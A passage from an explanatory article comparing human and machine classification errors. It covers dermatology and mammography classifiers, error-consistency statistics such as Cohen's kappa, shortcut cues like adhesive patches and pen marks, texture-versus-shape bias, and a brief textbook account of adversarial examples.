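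A cancer label required a biopsy, but a benign label could come from any of the four types of evidence, which imply very different things about how the lesion looked. The consensus cases are clear because two experts recognized them as harmless without a biopsy. If a network classifies one of those as melanoma, a reasonable first guess is that the error is non-human. The follow-up cases are less clear, since the Vienna dermatologists mostly monitored nevi that looked atypical. Biopsied nevi had usually worried someone enough to remove them. Sorting the 153 false alarms among the 220 errors by type of evidence would be an easy first check on how many involved clearly benign moles.

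A biopsy would be only a rough sign that a lesion looked suspicious. Brinker's pictures include two nevi that doctors had biopsied, but from the photographs, all 157 dermatologists would have reassured the patient about one and 156 would have done so about the other. Doctors sometimes remove a mole because the patient is anxious or because it has changed, and neither reason is visible in a single picture.

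HAM10000 also excludes cases with ambiguous pathology reports, such as those that favored a nevus but couldn't rule out an early melanoma. This gives researchers cleaner labels, but it removes some of the cases on which experts would disagree most. Tests on the remaining images will therefore make the boundary between benign and malignant lesions look sharper than it is in a clinic.

The remaining labels can still be wrong. Haggenmüller's panel overturned the hospital pathologist's diagnosis in 118 of 792 cases, including 23 that it changed from melanoma to nevus and 15 from nevus to melanoma. A network that classified one of those 23 lesions as a nevus would have missed a cancer according to the hospital's label but been right according to the panel's. When the panel had no majority, its most experienced member decided.

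Diagnostic standards also change over time. *Melanoma Diagnosis in the Mihm Era* describes a study at Massachusetts General Hospital in which pathologists re-read tissue from 20 years earlier without knowing the original diagnosis. They classified about a third of the lesions once called atypical nevi as melanomas. By the new reading, a dermatologist who had reassured those patients would have missed a cancer.

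### Counting experts picture by picture

The plausibility test, with dermatologists as the readers, doesn't require deciding in advance which lesions are clear. Researchers show the dermatologists each picture the model got wrong, without the model's answer, and ask for a diagnosis rather than a treatment decision. They call the model's error non-human only if almost no dermatologist makes the same mistake.

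Whether confusing a benign lesion with a malignant one is a non-human error depends on the picture, as Brinker's most extreme examples show. Of the 157 dermatologists, 127 would have reassured a patient who had a melanoma, and 156 would have biopsied or treated a nevus. A model that got either picture wrong would be making the same mistake as most of the dermatologists, though biopsy decisions are only a stand-in for diagnoses. But all 157 would have biopsied or treated two other melanomas, so missing one of those would be a non-human error by almost any standard.

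The following example uses invented counts. A classifier has confused benign and malignant lesions in eight pictures, and 50 dermatologists have diagnosed each picture. An error counts as human-like if at least five dermatologists share it, non-human if at most one does, and unresolved if two to four do.

| Picture | True diagnosis | Classifier's answer | Dermatologists with the same answer | Result |
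|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nevus | Melanoma | 31 of 50 | Human-like |
| 2 | Nevus | Melanoma | 12 of 50 | Human-like |
| 3 | Benign keratosis | Melanoma | 22 of 50 | Human-like |
| 4 | Nevus | Melanoma | 0 of 50 | Non-human |
| 5 | Nevus | Melanoma | 3 of 50 | Unresolved |
| 6 | Melanoma | Nevus | 27 of 50 | Human-like |
| 7 | Melanoma | Nevus | 9 of 50 | Human-like |
| 8 | Melanoma | Nevus | 1 of 50 | Non-human |

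Under the superclass rule, all eight errors would be non-human. The reader counts support that classification for two of them, and only the counts distinguish picture 1 from picture 4.

If none of 50 dermatologists makes a particular error, up to 6% of all dermatologists might still make it, at 95% confidence. With 157 dermatologists, that limit falls to about 2%. Training also changes how many people make an error. In *Human–computer collaboration for skin cancer recognition* (2020), Tschandl, Rinner, Kittler and their co-authors taught medical students to look for sun damage in the skin around a lesion. The students' correct diagnoses of pigmented actinic keratosis rose from 32.5% to 47.3%, so some of their common errors must have become less frequent.

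Much of the data for a real test already exists. For the same experiments, 302 raters, over half of them board-certified dermatologists, gave 13,428 ratings of ISIC 2018 test images and other pictures. Academic Torrents, a site for sharing research data, offers the ratings of the test images for download. The official test set has 1,512 images according to ISIC's *Challenge 2018* page, and Mohammadi-Seif and Baeza-Yates also tested their network on 1,512 images. They describe their test set as a random 15% sample, so the match could be a coincidence. If the images are the same, someone could compare the 220 errors with human answers without recruiting new raters.

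### Harm with or without the label

Until somebody does that, nobody knows how many of the 220 errors are non-human. The evidence from dermatologists and pathologists makes it very likely that many are human-like, especially those involving early melanomas or atypical nevi. Being human-like doesn't make an error less harmful. In the invented example, the patients in pictures 6 and 8 both go home with an untreated melanoma, although 27 dermatologists would have made the error on picture 6 and only one would have made the error on picture 8.

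Mohammadi-Seif and Baeza-Yates defend their method by saying that it targets harm, and this defense therefore holds for errors that people also make. If a developer exempted human-like errors, the classifier would keep missing the cancers that doctors also tend to miss. Such errors can sometimes be avoided. The network that Maron and colleagues trained recognized 85% of the melanomas, while the dermatologists recognized 59%, so photographs can contain evidence of cancer that dermatologists overlook.

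The defense works better for missed cancers than for false alarms, which made up most of the 220 errors. Dermatologists deliberately biopsy many moles that turn out to be harmless, to avoid missing a melanoma. A classifier's false alarms may reflect the same sensible trade-off, which "semantically incoherent" describes poorly. A developer who wants fewer missed cancers can count them, and needs reader data only to claim that the network also fails in ways that doctors would not.

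## Measuring whether models err as people do

Researchers have recorded how people and models classify the same photographs of everyday objects, such as bears, clocks and trucks. They compare the answers using several scores, each of which fits a different sense of "human-like". The score that takes the least work doesn't require human answers.

### Distance in a category tree

The tree distance between two classes is the number of steps between them in a tree of categories. It is the $d$ in Olmo and colleagues' path similarity. To score a classifier, a researcher averages the distance between the true and predicted classes over all its errors. Researchers who work with such trees often call this measure "mistake severity", although it measures semantic distance rather than harm.

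In the invented example of classifiers A and B, the four lesion types form a small tree, with two types on a benign branch and two on a malignant one. Types on the same branch are two steps apart, and types on different branches are four steps apart. Classifier A made 16 errors of two steps and four errors of four steps, for an average of 2.4 steps. Classifier B was just as accurate, but its errors averaged 3.6 steps.

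The average distance is calculated only over errors, so it can improve while the classifier gets worse. If A made 20 more errors, all between types on the same branch, its accuracy would fall to 60% and its average distance would drop to 2.2.

Like the superclass rule, tree distance does not depend on the image, so mistaking a cat for a dog counts the same in a blurred photograph as in a sharp one. It can also assign a large distance to things that look alike, such as a coiled garden hose and a snake.

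### Error consistency

Error consistency compares a model with a person picture by picture. Robert Geirhos, Kristof Meding and Felix Wichmann proposed it in 2020. They borrowed Cohen's κ (kappa), a statistic from 1960 for agreement between two judges. The person and the model look at the same pictures, and the researcher records only whether each was right or wrong. The observed agreement, $p_{obs}$, is the share of pictures on which both were right or both were wrong. Two accurate observers will often both be right by chance, so the formula subtracts the agreement expected if their errors fell independently:

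$$\kappa = \frac{p_{obs} - p_{exp}}{1 - p_{exp}}$$

If a person is right on a share $a$ of the pictures and a model on a share $b$, and their errors are independent, their expected agreement is $ab + (1-a)(1-b)$. For example, if each gets 80 of 100 pictures right, the expected agreement is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. Their actual agreement depends on how many pictures they both get wrong.

| | 6 shared errors | 12 shared errors |
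|---|---|---|
| Both right | 66 | 72 |
| Only the person wrong | 14 | 8 |
| Only the model wrong | 14 | 8 |
| Both wrong | 6 | 12 |
| Observed agreement | 0.72 | 0.84 |
| κ | 0.04 / 0.32 = 0.125 | 0.16 / 0.32 = 0.5 |

If the two share four errors, as expected by chance, κ is 0. If they share all 20, κ is 1. If they share none, κ is −0.25, because they agree less often than independent observers would.

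Klein, Meyen and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, proved that κ can be read as a share of copied answers when the two observers are equally accurate. If a model copied whether the person was right or wrong on some share of the pictures, and erred independently at the same rate on the rest, κ would equal the share it copied. A κ of 0.5 would mean 50 copied pictures out of 100. Those would include 10 of the person's errors, and the other 50 pictures would add two shared errors by chance, giving the 12 in the table. A κ of 0.125 would mean only 12.5 copied pictures in 100. Real models don't copy anyone, but a model with a κ of 0.3 behaves as if it took three answers in ten from the person.

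### Which wrong answer

κ is the same whatever the wrong answers were. Xu, Bikakis and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Error Alignment for Decision-Making Systems*, ask readers to imagine two systems with almost the same accuracy, one of which classifies bears as cats and the other as books. If both fail on the same bears as a person does, they get the same κ. Xu and colleagues compare this with marking a multiple-choice test. Two students who get the same questions wrong may simply have found the same questions hard, but if they also tick the same wrong options, they probably share a misunderstanding.

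Their misclassification agreement therefore uses only the pictures that both observers got wrong, and applies Cohen's κ to the answers:

$$\mathrm{MA} = \frac{\tilde p_o - \tilde p_e}{1 - \tilde p_e}, \qquad \tilde p_e = \sum_i \hat p_i^{A}\,\hat p_i^{B}$$

Here $\tilde p_o$ is the share of these pictures on which both observers gave the same wrong answer, and $\hat p_i^{A}$ and $\hat p_i^{B}$ are the shares that each observer assigned to class $i$. Suppose the 12 shared errors in the table are all pictures of bears, and the person took six for dogs, three for cats and three for elephants. Two models each have a κ of 0.5 with the person. The first also answered "dog" six times, "cat" three times and "elephant" three times, and matched the person on nine pictures. Chance agreement is 0.25 + 0.0625 + 0.0625 = 0.375, so its misclassification agreement is (0.75 − 0.375) / 0.625 = 0.6. The second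 took all 12 bears for boats or chairs, so it never matched the person and its misclassification agreement is 0.

Both scores require the person and the model to see the same pictures. Xu and colleagues also propose class-level error divergence, which needs only two confusion matrices. For each true class, a researcher takes the wrong answers of each observer and turns them into shares, after adding half a count to every class so that no share is zero. The Jensen–Shannon divergence then measures how far apart the two sets of shares, $P$ and $Q$, are:

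$$\mathrm{JSD}(P,Q) = \tfrac12\sum_i P_i \log_2\frac{P_i}{M_i} + \tfrac12\sum_i Q_i \log_2\frac{Q_i}{M_i}, \qquad M = \tfrac12(P+Q)$$

The divergence is 0 when the shares are identical and 1 when they have no class in common. For example, classifier A mistook one melanoma for a nevus and four for basal cell carcinomas. Classifier B mistook five for nevi, two for benign keratoses and one for a basal cell carcinoma. Their divergence for melanomas is about 0.21. *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (Xu, Dickens and colleagues, 2026) computes the final score by averaging the divergences over the true classes, weighting each class by how many errors it contributes.

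This makes the score useful for old results available only as tables, or for comparing doctors at one hospital with a model tested at another. But it can't show whether the errors fell on the same pictures. A person and a model that mistake the same proportion of bears for dogs have a divergence near 0, even if the person makes the mistake only in foggy pictures and the model only in sunny ones.

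κ and misclassification agreement often diverge in real data. Xu and colleagues found that on heavily distorted pictures, many pairs of observers had a high κ but low misclassification agreement, meaning that they failed on the same pictures but gave different wrong answers. Other pairs, mostly very accurate ones, had little overlap in which pictures they got wrong but gave similar answers on the few they both missed.

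### How far to trust a score

κ can be low even when a model errs only where a person does. Suppose the person still gets 80 of 100 pictures right but the model gets 95, and all five of the model's errors are among the person's 20. Observed agreement is 0.85, expected agreement is 0.77, and κ is only 0.35, the highest value possible with these error counts. If the model gets every picture right and the person misses some, κ is 0. If both get every picture right, κ is undefined because the formula divides zero by zero.

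Klein and colleagues point out that differences in accuracy can affect the best-known comparisons of people and machines. People in an experiment tend to be about equally accurate, while a model may be much more or less accurate than they are, so κ would tend to be higher between two people even if models failed on the same pictures. They recommend using pictures that people get right about half the time, because κ then equals the share of copied answers whatever the model's accuracy. As a practical target, they suggest around 75% accuracy, and no more than 90%.

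κ is a poor measure of non-human errors on easy pictures. If people get every picture right and a model gets five wrong, people share none of the model's errors, and κ is 0. But κ is also 0 when a model shares as many errors with people as expected by chance. To tell these cases apart, a researcher has to count how many people make each of the model's errors.

κ is noisy, too. In the example with 100 pictures, a seventh shared error would raise it from 0.125 to 0.19. Klein and colleagues estimate the uncertainty by bootstrapping. A program draws a new set of pictures at random from the original ones, allowing repeats, and recalculates κ. It does this thousands of times, and the middle 95% of the results form the confidence interval. In their simulations, the interval still spanned about 0.2 with 400 pictures, which is roughly the gap between people and machines that earlier experiments had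 found. They advise at least 1,000 pictures per observer. Misclassification agreement needs more still, since it uses only shared errors. Two observers who are each right 95% of the time, and whose errors are independent, would share about one error in 400 pictures.

Klein and colleagues then recalculated the results of *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*, a 2021 paper by Geirhos and colleagues. The paper compared 52 networks with people, usually four to six per kind of picture, and its data became a standard benchmark, model-vs-human. The recalculation confirmed the main finding that people were more consistent with each other than with any network. The ranking of the networks was much less certain. The order stayed roughly the same across resamplings, but every network's confidence interval overlapped its neighbor's. Brain-Score, a public ranking of networks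 by their resemblance to the brain, uses the same human data. On its error-consistency scores, any of the top ten networks could have been the second best. Claims that one network's errors are more human-like than another's therefore need confidence intervals, which much of the older literature does not report.

### Machines resemble each other

In *Human and AI Perceptual Differences in Image Classification Errors*, Liu, Wei and colleagues (2023) tested whether networks pick up people's mistakes when they learn from labels that contain them. They used CIFAR-10 pictures and three sets of labels from crowd workers, which were right 82% to 83% of the time. They trained 13 classifiers on 40,000 pictures with these labels, using methods designed to cope with wrong labels, and tested them on another 10,000. All 13 were more accurate than the workers, at 84.5% to 90.0%.

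When two classifiers were both wrong, they tended to give the same wrong answer. A classifier and a worker did this much less often. The result held when Liu and colleagues trained the classifiers on different sets of labels, and again when they used three different network designs, so neither shared labels nor a shared design fully explains it. The workers shared wrong answers with each other less often than the classifiers did, perhaps partly because each set of labels combines many people's work.

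The researchers also sorted the pictures by difficulty. The classifiers did badly on the pictures that people found hard, as measured by how long people took or how much they disagreed. But people did only slightly worse on the pictures that the classifiers found hard, and they were more accurate than a classifier on the pictures where it had low confidence. So the classifiers shared most of the human difficulties and had some of their own.

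Xu and colleagues found a similar order in the model-vs-human data. Some pairs of models made the most similar errors, pairs of people were in between, and person-model pairs made the least similar errors on average. A hospital that used two networks to check each other could therefore easily miss an error that both make, which a person would be more likely to catch.

### How close models come to people

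In the model-vs-human experiments, people saw a picture for a fifth of a second, followed by a burst of visual noise, and then chose one of 16 categories, such as bear, bottle or truck. Geirhos and colleagues had altered most of the pictures, for example by lowering the contrast, adding noise or filling an outline with the texture of something else. Without such changes, people would make too few errors to compare. Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models*, give these averages:

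| Compared with a person | κ | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Another person | 0.43 | 72% |
| ViT-22B, a very large image classifier | 0.26 | 80% |
| OpenCLIP ViT-H-14, which learned from pictures with captions | 0.28 | 78% |
| Imagen, an image generator used as a classifier | 0.31 | 71% |
| The same OpenCLIP model, given blurred pictures | 0.37 | 72% |

Even people agree only moderately, as if one had copied somewhat more than four in ten answers from the other. For the last row, Wolff and colleagues blurred each picture before giving it to the model, without retraining the model. This brought κ much closer to the human figure. Blurring also lowered the model's accuracy to exactly the human average, which matters because κ can be high only when accuracies are similar. Wolff and colleagues argue that blurring works mainly because the human eye passes on little fine detail when a picture is shown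 so briefly.

They also calculated that the highest κ any classifier could reach on this benchmark is 0.67. This is well above the agreement between two people, presumably because a classifier could side with the majority on every picture, while individual people make their own mistakes. Agreement between people is therefore a useful reference point but not the maximum.

Newer models can be far more accurate than people without becoming much more like them. For *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) invented six distortions so artificial that they would rarely appear in training data. One rebuilds a photograph as a mosaic of other photographs, and another covers it in small stickers. Nineteen students classified 11,400 of the distorted pictures, with 2.5 seconds to look at each. They averaged 47.0% accuracy, and the best student reached 55.2%. The best of the 58 models tested reached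 67.5%. κ between models and people ranged from 0.15 to 0.45 according to the caption of the paper's plot, but from 0 to 0.4 according to its main text.

Li and colleagues conclude that models have improved without becoming more human-like. The result is hard to interpret, partly because each participant saw different pictures, so κ between people can't be calculated and compared with the range. Models and people also sometimes differ greatly in accuracy. On pictures with a checkerboard of light and dark squares, the most accurate model overall was right 97.2% of the time and the average participant 53.1%. With those accuracies, κ can't exceed about 0.06, even if people also make every error that the model makes.

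### Sorting pictures by human difficulty

*Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* deals with a further problem, which is that the strengths of different distortions have no common scale. Nobody can say in advance how much blur is as bad as a given amount of noise. Xu and colleagues therefore measured each distortion by its effect on people. They converted accuracy $a$ to $\ln\frac{a}{1-a}$, so that a small change near 100% counts for more, and calculated

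$$\Delta = \frac{\bar l_{d} - \bar l_{ud}}{s_{ud}}$$

where $\bar l_d$ is the average converted accuracy on the distorted pictures, $\bar l_{ud}$ is the average on undistorted ones and $s_{ud}$ is the standard deviation on undistorted ones. The undistorted average was 2.14, which corresponds to an accuracy of about 89%, with a standard deviation of 0.28. A distortion that brings people down to 70% therefore has a Δ of about −4.6, whether it is blur or noise.

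The distortions fell into four groups: nearly undistorted, mild, severe and extreme. Xu and colleagues left the extreme group out of the comparison with models because people were only guessing, and guesses have no pattern for a model to match. People often gave the same wrong answer on mildly distorted pictures, but less often on severely distorted ones. A slightly degraded picture can apparently suggest one alternative to nearly everyone.

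They then compared 31 models with people on both mild and severe distortions, combining κ with misclassification agreement and dividing by the same score between people. The models belonged to three families. Convolutional networks build up a picture from small neighboring regions. Vision transformers cut it into patches and relate every patch to every other. Vision-language models, such as CLIP, learn from pictures together with text. Vision-language models were the most consistently human-like. Convolutional networks matched people better than vision transformers did on mild distortions, but on severe ones the transformers did better and the convolutional networks' agreement with people came close to zero. (The paper's introduction has these two families the wrong way round.)

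A test using only mild distortions would therefore have favored convolutional networks, while one using only severe distortions would have favored transformers. Transformers were often more accurate than convolutional networks on nearly undistorted pictures, but that accuracy did not predict how human-like their errors would be under mild distortion.

Xu and colleagues conclude that no model comes close to agreeing with people as much as people agree with each other, although some came close on misclassification agreement alone when the distortion was mild. Their 31 models didn't include the large commercial systems. In *More Accurate, Less Human*, Athreya and Malladi (2026) tested 45 models, including 23 large commercial ones, on 80 silhouettes that ten people had also classified. Thirty-four of the models were more accurate than people. Four of these, all commercial, had a κ at least as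 high as people have with each other, and Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest. The median κ of the other 30 was 78% of the human figure.

Eighty pictures is a small sample by Klein and colleagues' standard, and recognizing silhouettes is a narrow task. Still, these four models show that a model can be highly accurate and make human-like errors. High accuracy didn't guarantee human-like errors, since several other commercial models were as accurate as the leaders but had a lower κ.

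### What changes the human side

The human answers in these comparisons depend on how long people look. In *HumanVQA*, Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked 153 people questions about pictures, such as where one object was in relation to another. In one condition, people saw the picture for 80 milliseconds and then read the question. In another, they read the question first and looked for as long as they liked. Across 960 questions with two possible answers, accuracy was 66.9% in the first condition and 81.0% in the second. Agreement (κ) between one participant and the majority of the others rose from 0.37 to 0.63.

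Of the 20 models that Kang and colleagues tested, 13 beat people who saw the picture only briefly, but only six beat people who had read the question and taken their time. Models that process the picture before they receive the question, like CLIP, tended to fail on the same items as people who saw it briefly, though the overlap was not much greater than expected from accuracy alone. Models that process picture and question together more closely resembled people who looked at their own pace. Most of the κ values for everyday objects come from people who saw each picture for a fifth of a second, so they may not apply to a user who studies a screen.

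Researchers can also try to make a model's answers more human by training it on people's answers. Hou (2026), in *HumanDec*, did this with four models and the model-vs-human data, and trained copies of the same models on the correct labels. Hou then tested all the models on data from a different experiment with 145 other people. When a person had given a wrong answer, the models trained on human answers gave that same answer 2.2 to 2.7 percentage points more often than the copies did. The copies were usually better at predicting people's answers overall. Training on human answers had therefore taught the models something about which mistakes people make, but the effect was small, and an overall score for predicting human answers would have missed it.

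### Medical and road images

All these experiments use everyday objects or scenes, and most of the κ values come from pictures that researchers deliberately distorted. A model with a κ of 0.3 on blurred bears and trucks may not have a similar κ on skin lesions. Nearly everyone can recognize a truck, but diagnosing skin lesions takes years of training, and even experts disagree about many of them. The reference point for skin lesions could therefore be much lower than 0.43.

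The melanoma experiment by Maron and colleagues allows a rough estimate of κ. The error rates of their network and dermatologists, and the share of errors they had in common, give a κ of about 0.06, when the maximum possible with those two accuracies was 0.58. But the experiment used only 100 pictures, all of biopsied lesions, and we can't tell whether 0.06 is unusually low without a κ between dermatologists, which might not be much higher.

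Studies like this one also ask only whether a lesion is benign or malignant. Misclassification agreement is then useless, because a doctor and a network that both misclassify a lesion must give the same wrong answer. Researchers would need to ask for a full diagnosis, such as one of the seven lesion types in ISIC 2018. They should also calculate κ separately for benign and malignant lesions. A single figure mixes false alarms with missed cancers, and the overlap between human and model errors can differ between the two. In the face-matching experiment, people shared many of the models' missed matches but few of their false matches. Separate figures also remove any overlap that arises only because melanomas are harder than moles for both doctors and networks to classify.

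On the road, the main difficulty is that errors are rare. Suppose a driver and a camera system each misread one road sign in 1,000, with a κ of 0.3. They would share about three errors in 10,000 signs, so collecting 30 shared errors would take 100,000 signs, and the driver would have to read them all too. Distorting the pictures produces errors faster, but the results then depend on the distortion chosen. A mosaic of other photographs has little in common with fog or low sun, and the rankings by Xu and colleagues changed even when only the strength of the distortion varied. A driver also sees a sign grow larger over several seconds, in a place where signs usually stand, while people in the model-vs-human experiments saw a single picture for a fifth of a second.

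## Why models make errors people would not, and how attackers cause them

A low κ shows that a model and people fail on different pictures, but not what the model relied on. Often it is a cue that appeared with the right answer in the training pictures but that people would ignore, like the snow behind the wolves. Researchers call such a cue a shortcut. An attacker can also cause errors deliberately by changing a picture so slightly that people don't notice.

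### From a colored sticker to a missed cancer

About half of the benign images in the ISIC collection of skin lesions show a colored adhesive patch beside the lesion, according to *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution* (2025). In this collection, the patch is excellent evidence that a lesion is benign, so a network trained on the images can learn to rely on it. A dermatologist would ignore the patch because it has nothing to do with the diagnosis.

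Suppose a training set has 1,000 pictures of benign lesions, 500 of them with a brightly colored patch next to the lesion, and 1,000 pictures of malignant lesions without a patch. A network can get those 500 pictures right by detecting the patch's color and sharp edge, which is much easier than judging irregular pigment, so training strengthens the link between patches and the benign label. The test pictures come from the same collection, so the cue still works and the accuracy looks fine. But when a patient has a melanoma with a patch next to it, the network classifies the melanoma as benign.

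Xiang, Zhang and Mao (2026), in *S²COPE*, inserted a patch into pictures of malignant lesions that a classifier had got right, and the classifier then got 74.9% of them wrong. Next they used a model that describes pictures in words to find the training images with patches, removed those images and retrained the classifier. The error rate fell only to 59.9%. This may be because their search missed about one patch image in six, and because they retrained only a simple final step on top of fixed image features. A bright patch might also disturb a classifier that never learned to link patches with benign lesions.

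Pen marks cause the opposite error. Doctors often mark a suspicious lesion with violet ink before surgery. *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (2019) reports a test of a network approved as a medical device in Europe, using photographs of the same 130 lesions with and without ink. Of the 107 harmless moles, the network flagged 17 as melanomas without ink and 58 with it. When the researchers cropped the marked pictures to show only the lesion, it flagged three. Since the moles were the same each time, the ink must have caused the extra false alarms. A plausible explanation, which the researchers only suggest, is that ink was common in the melanoma pictures used for training.

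Rulers are a less certain case. *CAMEO* (2026) points out that clinicians measure the lesions that worry them, so a ruler in the picture is associated with malignancy. In the ISIC 2019 images, *ICON decomposition* (2026) reports a correlation of only 0.18 between rulers and melanoma, using annotations that list 260 pictures with rulers. *DermArtifactDB* (2026) counted every picture showing any part of a ruler and found rulers in 20.3% of 19,000 images from the same collection. The correlation could well change with the fuller count.

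A correlation in the data shows that a shortcut is available, but not that a network uses it. Janizek, Xu and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this with simple colored shapes in *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models*. They trained models to treat a cue as evidence against a label, then audited them on pictures where the cue was correlated with that label. A method that used only correlations between the cue and the models' answers identified the direction of the effect correctly 18% of the time. Their method, which uses the models' internal activity, was correct 92% of the time, although in other tests it failed on cues about an object's position in the picture.

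### Texture or shape

A shortcut can also be part of the object. An animal's fur, for example, is often enough to identify it without its outline. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2018), Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues tested whether convolutional networks identify objects this way after training on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes. They made 1,280 cue-conflict images, such as a cat with an elephant's skin, using a program that repaints one picture in the style of another. People saw each image for 0.3 seconds and picked one of 16 categories. The instructions favored neither shape nor texture.

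If $n_s$ answers name the shape and $n_t$ name the texture, the shape bias is

$$\frac{n_s}{n_s+n_t}$$

and answers that name neither don't count. People's shape bias was 95.9%. The four networks scored between 17.2% and 42.9%, with ResNet-50 at 22.1%. ResNet-50 classified the cat with elephant skin as an Indian elephant.

Training on ImageNet does little to make a network learn outlines. Geirhos and colleagues report that a network restricted to 9-by-9-pixel squares had the right class among its top five answers for 70% of ImageNet pictures. They then repainted the collection in the styles of random paintings, so that texture no longer predicted the class. A ResNet-50 trained on the repainted pictures had a shape bias of 81%. The preference for texture therefore depended on the training data and wasn't fixed by the network's design. The retrained network classified only 60.2% of ordinary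 photographs correctly, compared with 76.1% for the standard one, but training on both kinds of picture raised accuracy to 76.7%.

These experiments became the standard account of how networks differ from people, but later researchers have criticized them on several points. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, note that the borrowed textures also contained color and pieces of outline, and filled the background as well as the object. People answered by clicking on silhouettes, which may have biased them toward shape. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, add that the ratio doesn't show how often a network recognized either cue. A network that names the shape 8% of the time and the texture 2% of the time gets the same score as one with 80% and 20%. When Kim and colleagues let convolutional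 networks choose from all their classes, the networks named the shape of 4% of the cue-conflict images, the texture of 21%, and neither for the rest.

Burgert and colleagues avoided the conflict by weakening one cue at a time. Twenty people and a range of networks classified 800 photographs and altered copies of them. Cutting a picture into tiles and shuffling them disrupts shape but keeps texture, while a smoothing filter does roughly the reverse. The table shows how much of their normal accuracy the people and networks kept on the altered copies.

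| | 9 tiles shuffled | 36 tiles shuffled | Texture smoothed | Color removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| CLIP | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

A network that relied mainly on texture should still classify images well when their tiles are shuffled, but the basic ResNet-50 did not. Burgert and colleagues conclude that it relied on local shape, meaning small parts such as an ear or a wheel. But by their own measure, the smoothing filter left about half of the texture in place, so the 80% may understate how much the network needed texture. Kim and colleagues also object that the experiments don't fully account for fine texture. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) again found that standard networks mostly classified by texture, though it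 tested them on conflict images of the disputed kind.

The dispute is partly about what counts as texture and what counts as local shape. Either way, the older networks depended on small-scale detail that people did not need, and better training reduced this difference. The vision-language model CLIP was almost indistinguishable from people in this test, which fits Xu and colleagues' finding that such models made the most consistently human-like errors.

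Newer vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures in words, still rely on different cues from people. *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues, 2024) found that such models had a shape bias of 53% to 74% on the original cue-conflict images when they answered multiple-choice questions. *Steering What VLMs Should See Beyond the Limits of Prompting* (Gavrikov, Uselis and colleagues, 2026) tested seven other conflicts and collected ten human answers per image. In one conflict, each image combined the coarse, blurry structure of one object with the fine detail of another. People named the coarse object 79.5% of the time, compared with 44.1% for Gemma-4-12B and 55.8% for Qwen3.5-9B, though people's preference would probably weaken if they viewed the images from closer up. Models can be either more or less distracted by text than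 people are. When an image showed an object with another object's name written across it, people named the pictured object 67.5% of the time, compared with 93.4% for Gemma-4-12B and 56.7% for InternVL3.5-8B.

Asking a model to use a particular cue sometimes works. When told to go by the written word, all four models in the main results did so at least 98% of the time. But Gemma-4-12B went by the coarse structure only 56.5% of the time when told to. Tests of the models' internal activity suggest that the language part receives too little information about some cues for an instruction to help.

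### Radiologists and networks on blurred mammograms

*Differences between human and machine perception in medical diagnosis* (Makino, Jastrzębski and colleagues, 2022) tested medical experts, unlike the experiments above. Ten radiologists each read the same 720 breast-screening exams once and judged whether each breast had a malignant lesion. For each reading, the researchers filtered out fine detail at one of nine levels chosen at random, from no blur to severe blur. Five trained copies of a network judged every exam at every level. The researchers then used a statistical model to separate the effect of blur from the difficulty of the exam and the habits of the individual reader.

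The results depended on the type of lesion. Some cancers appear as microcalcifications, tiny white specks of calcium that blur easily hides. Blurring these made both radiologists and networks less confident and worse at telling malignant cases from the rest. Other cancers appear as soft tissue lesions, such as masses. Blurring these had almost no effect on the radiologists but clearly impaired the networks, which must have been using fine detail that the radiologists didn't need. When Makino and colleagues pooled the two types, the difference between radiologists and networks disappeared.

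Seven radiologists also outlined up to three suspicious regions per image in 120 of the exams. For soft tissue lesions, blurring everything outside the outlines hurt the networks' performance about as much as blurring the whole image. Much of the detail the networks relied on was in tissue that no radiologist had marked.

Networks trained on blurred images separated malignant from other cases about as well as the original networks did on sharp ones. So even if the detail lost to blurring is a real sign of cancer that radiologists overlook, networks can do without it. The result also means that much of the original drop came from testing networks on a kind of image they had never seen. The sample was small, with only about 30 malignant soft tissue lesions. The experiment is good evidence that networks and radiologists use different cues for these lesions, but it doesn't show how many of the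 networks' errors a radiologist would have avoided.

Burgert and colleagues later removed shape, texture and color from five sets of medical images, and found that networks trained on most of these sets depended heavily on color. They didn't test doctors on the same images. Color is a legitimate sign in many diagnoses, so relying on it isn't necessarily a shortcut.

### Adversarial examples

Ordinary damage to a picture can also cause errors. In *Assessing Robustness of Deep learning Methods in Dermatological Workflow*, Mishra, Imaizumi and colleagues (2020) added black and white specks to up to 5% of the pixels in photographs of skin diseases, and a network's accuracy fell from 86.9% to 68.3%. They call this an adversarial test, but they did not choose the specks to cause errors. In an adversarial example, an attacker chooses every change for that purpose and can keep the changes too small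 to see.

The attack uses the same calculation as training, except that the attacker keeps the weights fixed and works out how to change the picture $x$ instead. To get a chosen class $t$, the attacker computes the loss $L$ as if $t$ were the true label and shifts every pixel value slightly in the direction that lowers it:

$$x' = x - \varepsilon \,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x,t)\big)$$

The number $\varepsilon$ limits how far any pixel value may move. Stronger attacks repeat this in many smaller steps.

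Such small changes can have a large effect because there are many of them. Suppose the true class's lead over class $t$ is a weighted sum of the 150,528 numbers in a picture, each between 0 and 1, and every weight is 0.01 or −0.01. The attacker changes each number by 0.004, about one of the 256 brightness levels a screen can show. Each change moves the lead by 0.00004, but if all of them favor class $t$, together they move it by 6. A true class that was ahead by 3, or odds of 20 to 1, ends up behind by 3. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out and typically move the lead by less than 0.02. Real networks aren't simple weighted sums, but Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued that they behave enough like them for the attack to work. In their best-known example, a network classified a photograph as a panda with 57.7%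 confidence and the altered copy as a gibbon with 99.3% confidence.

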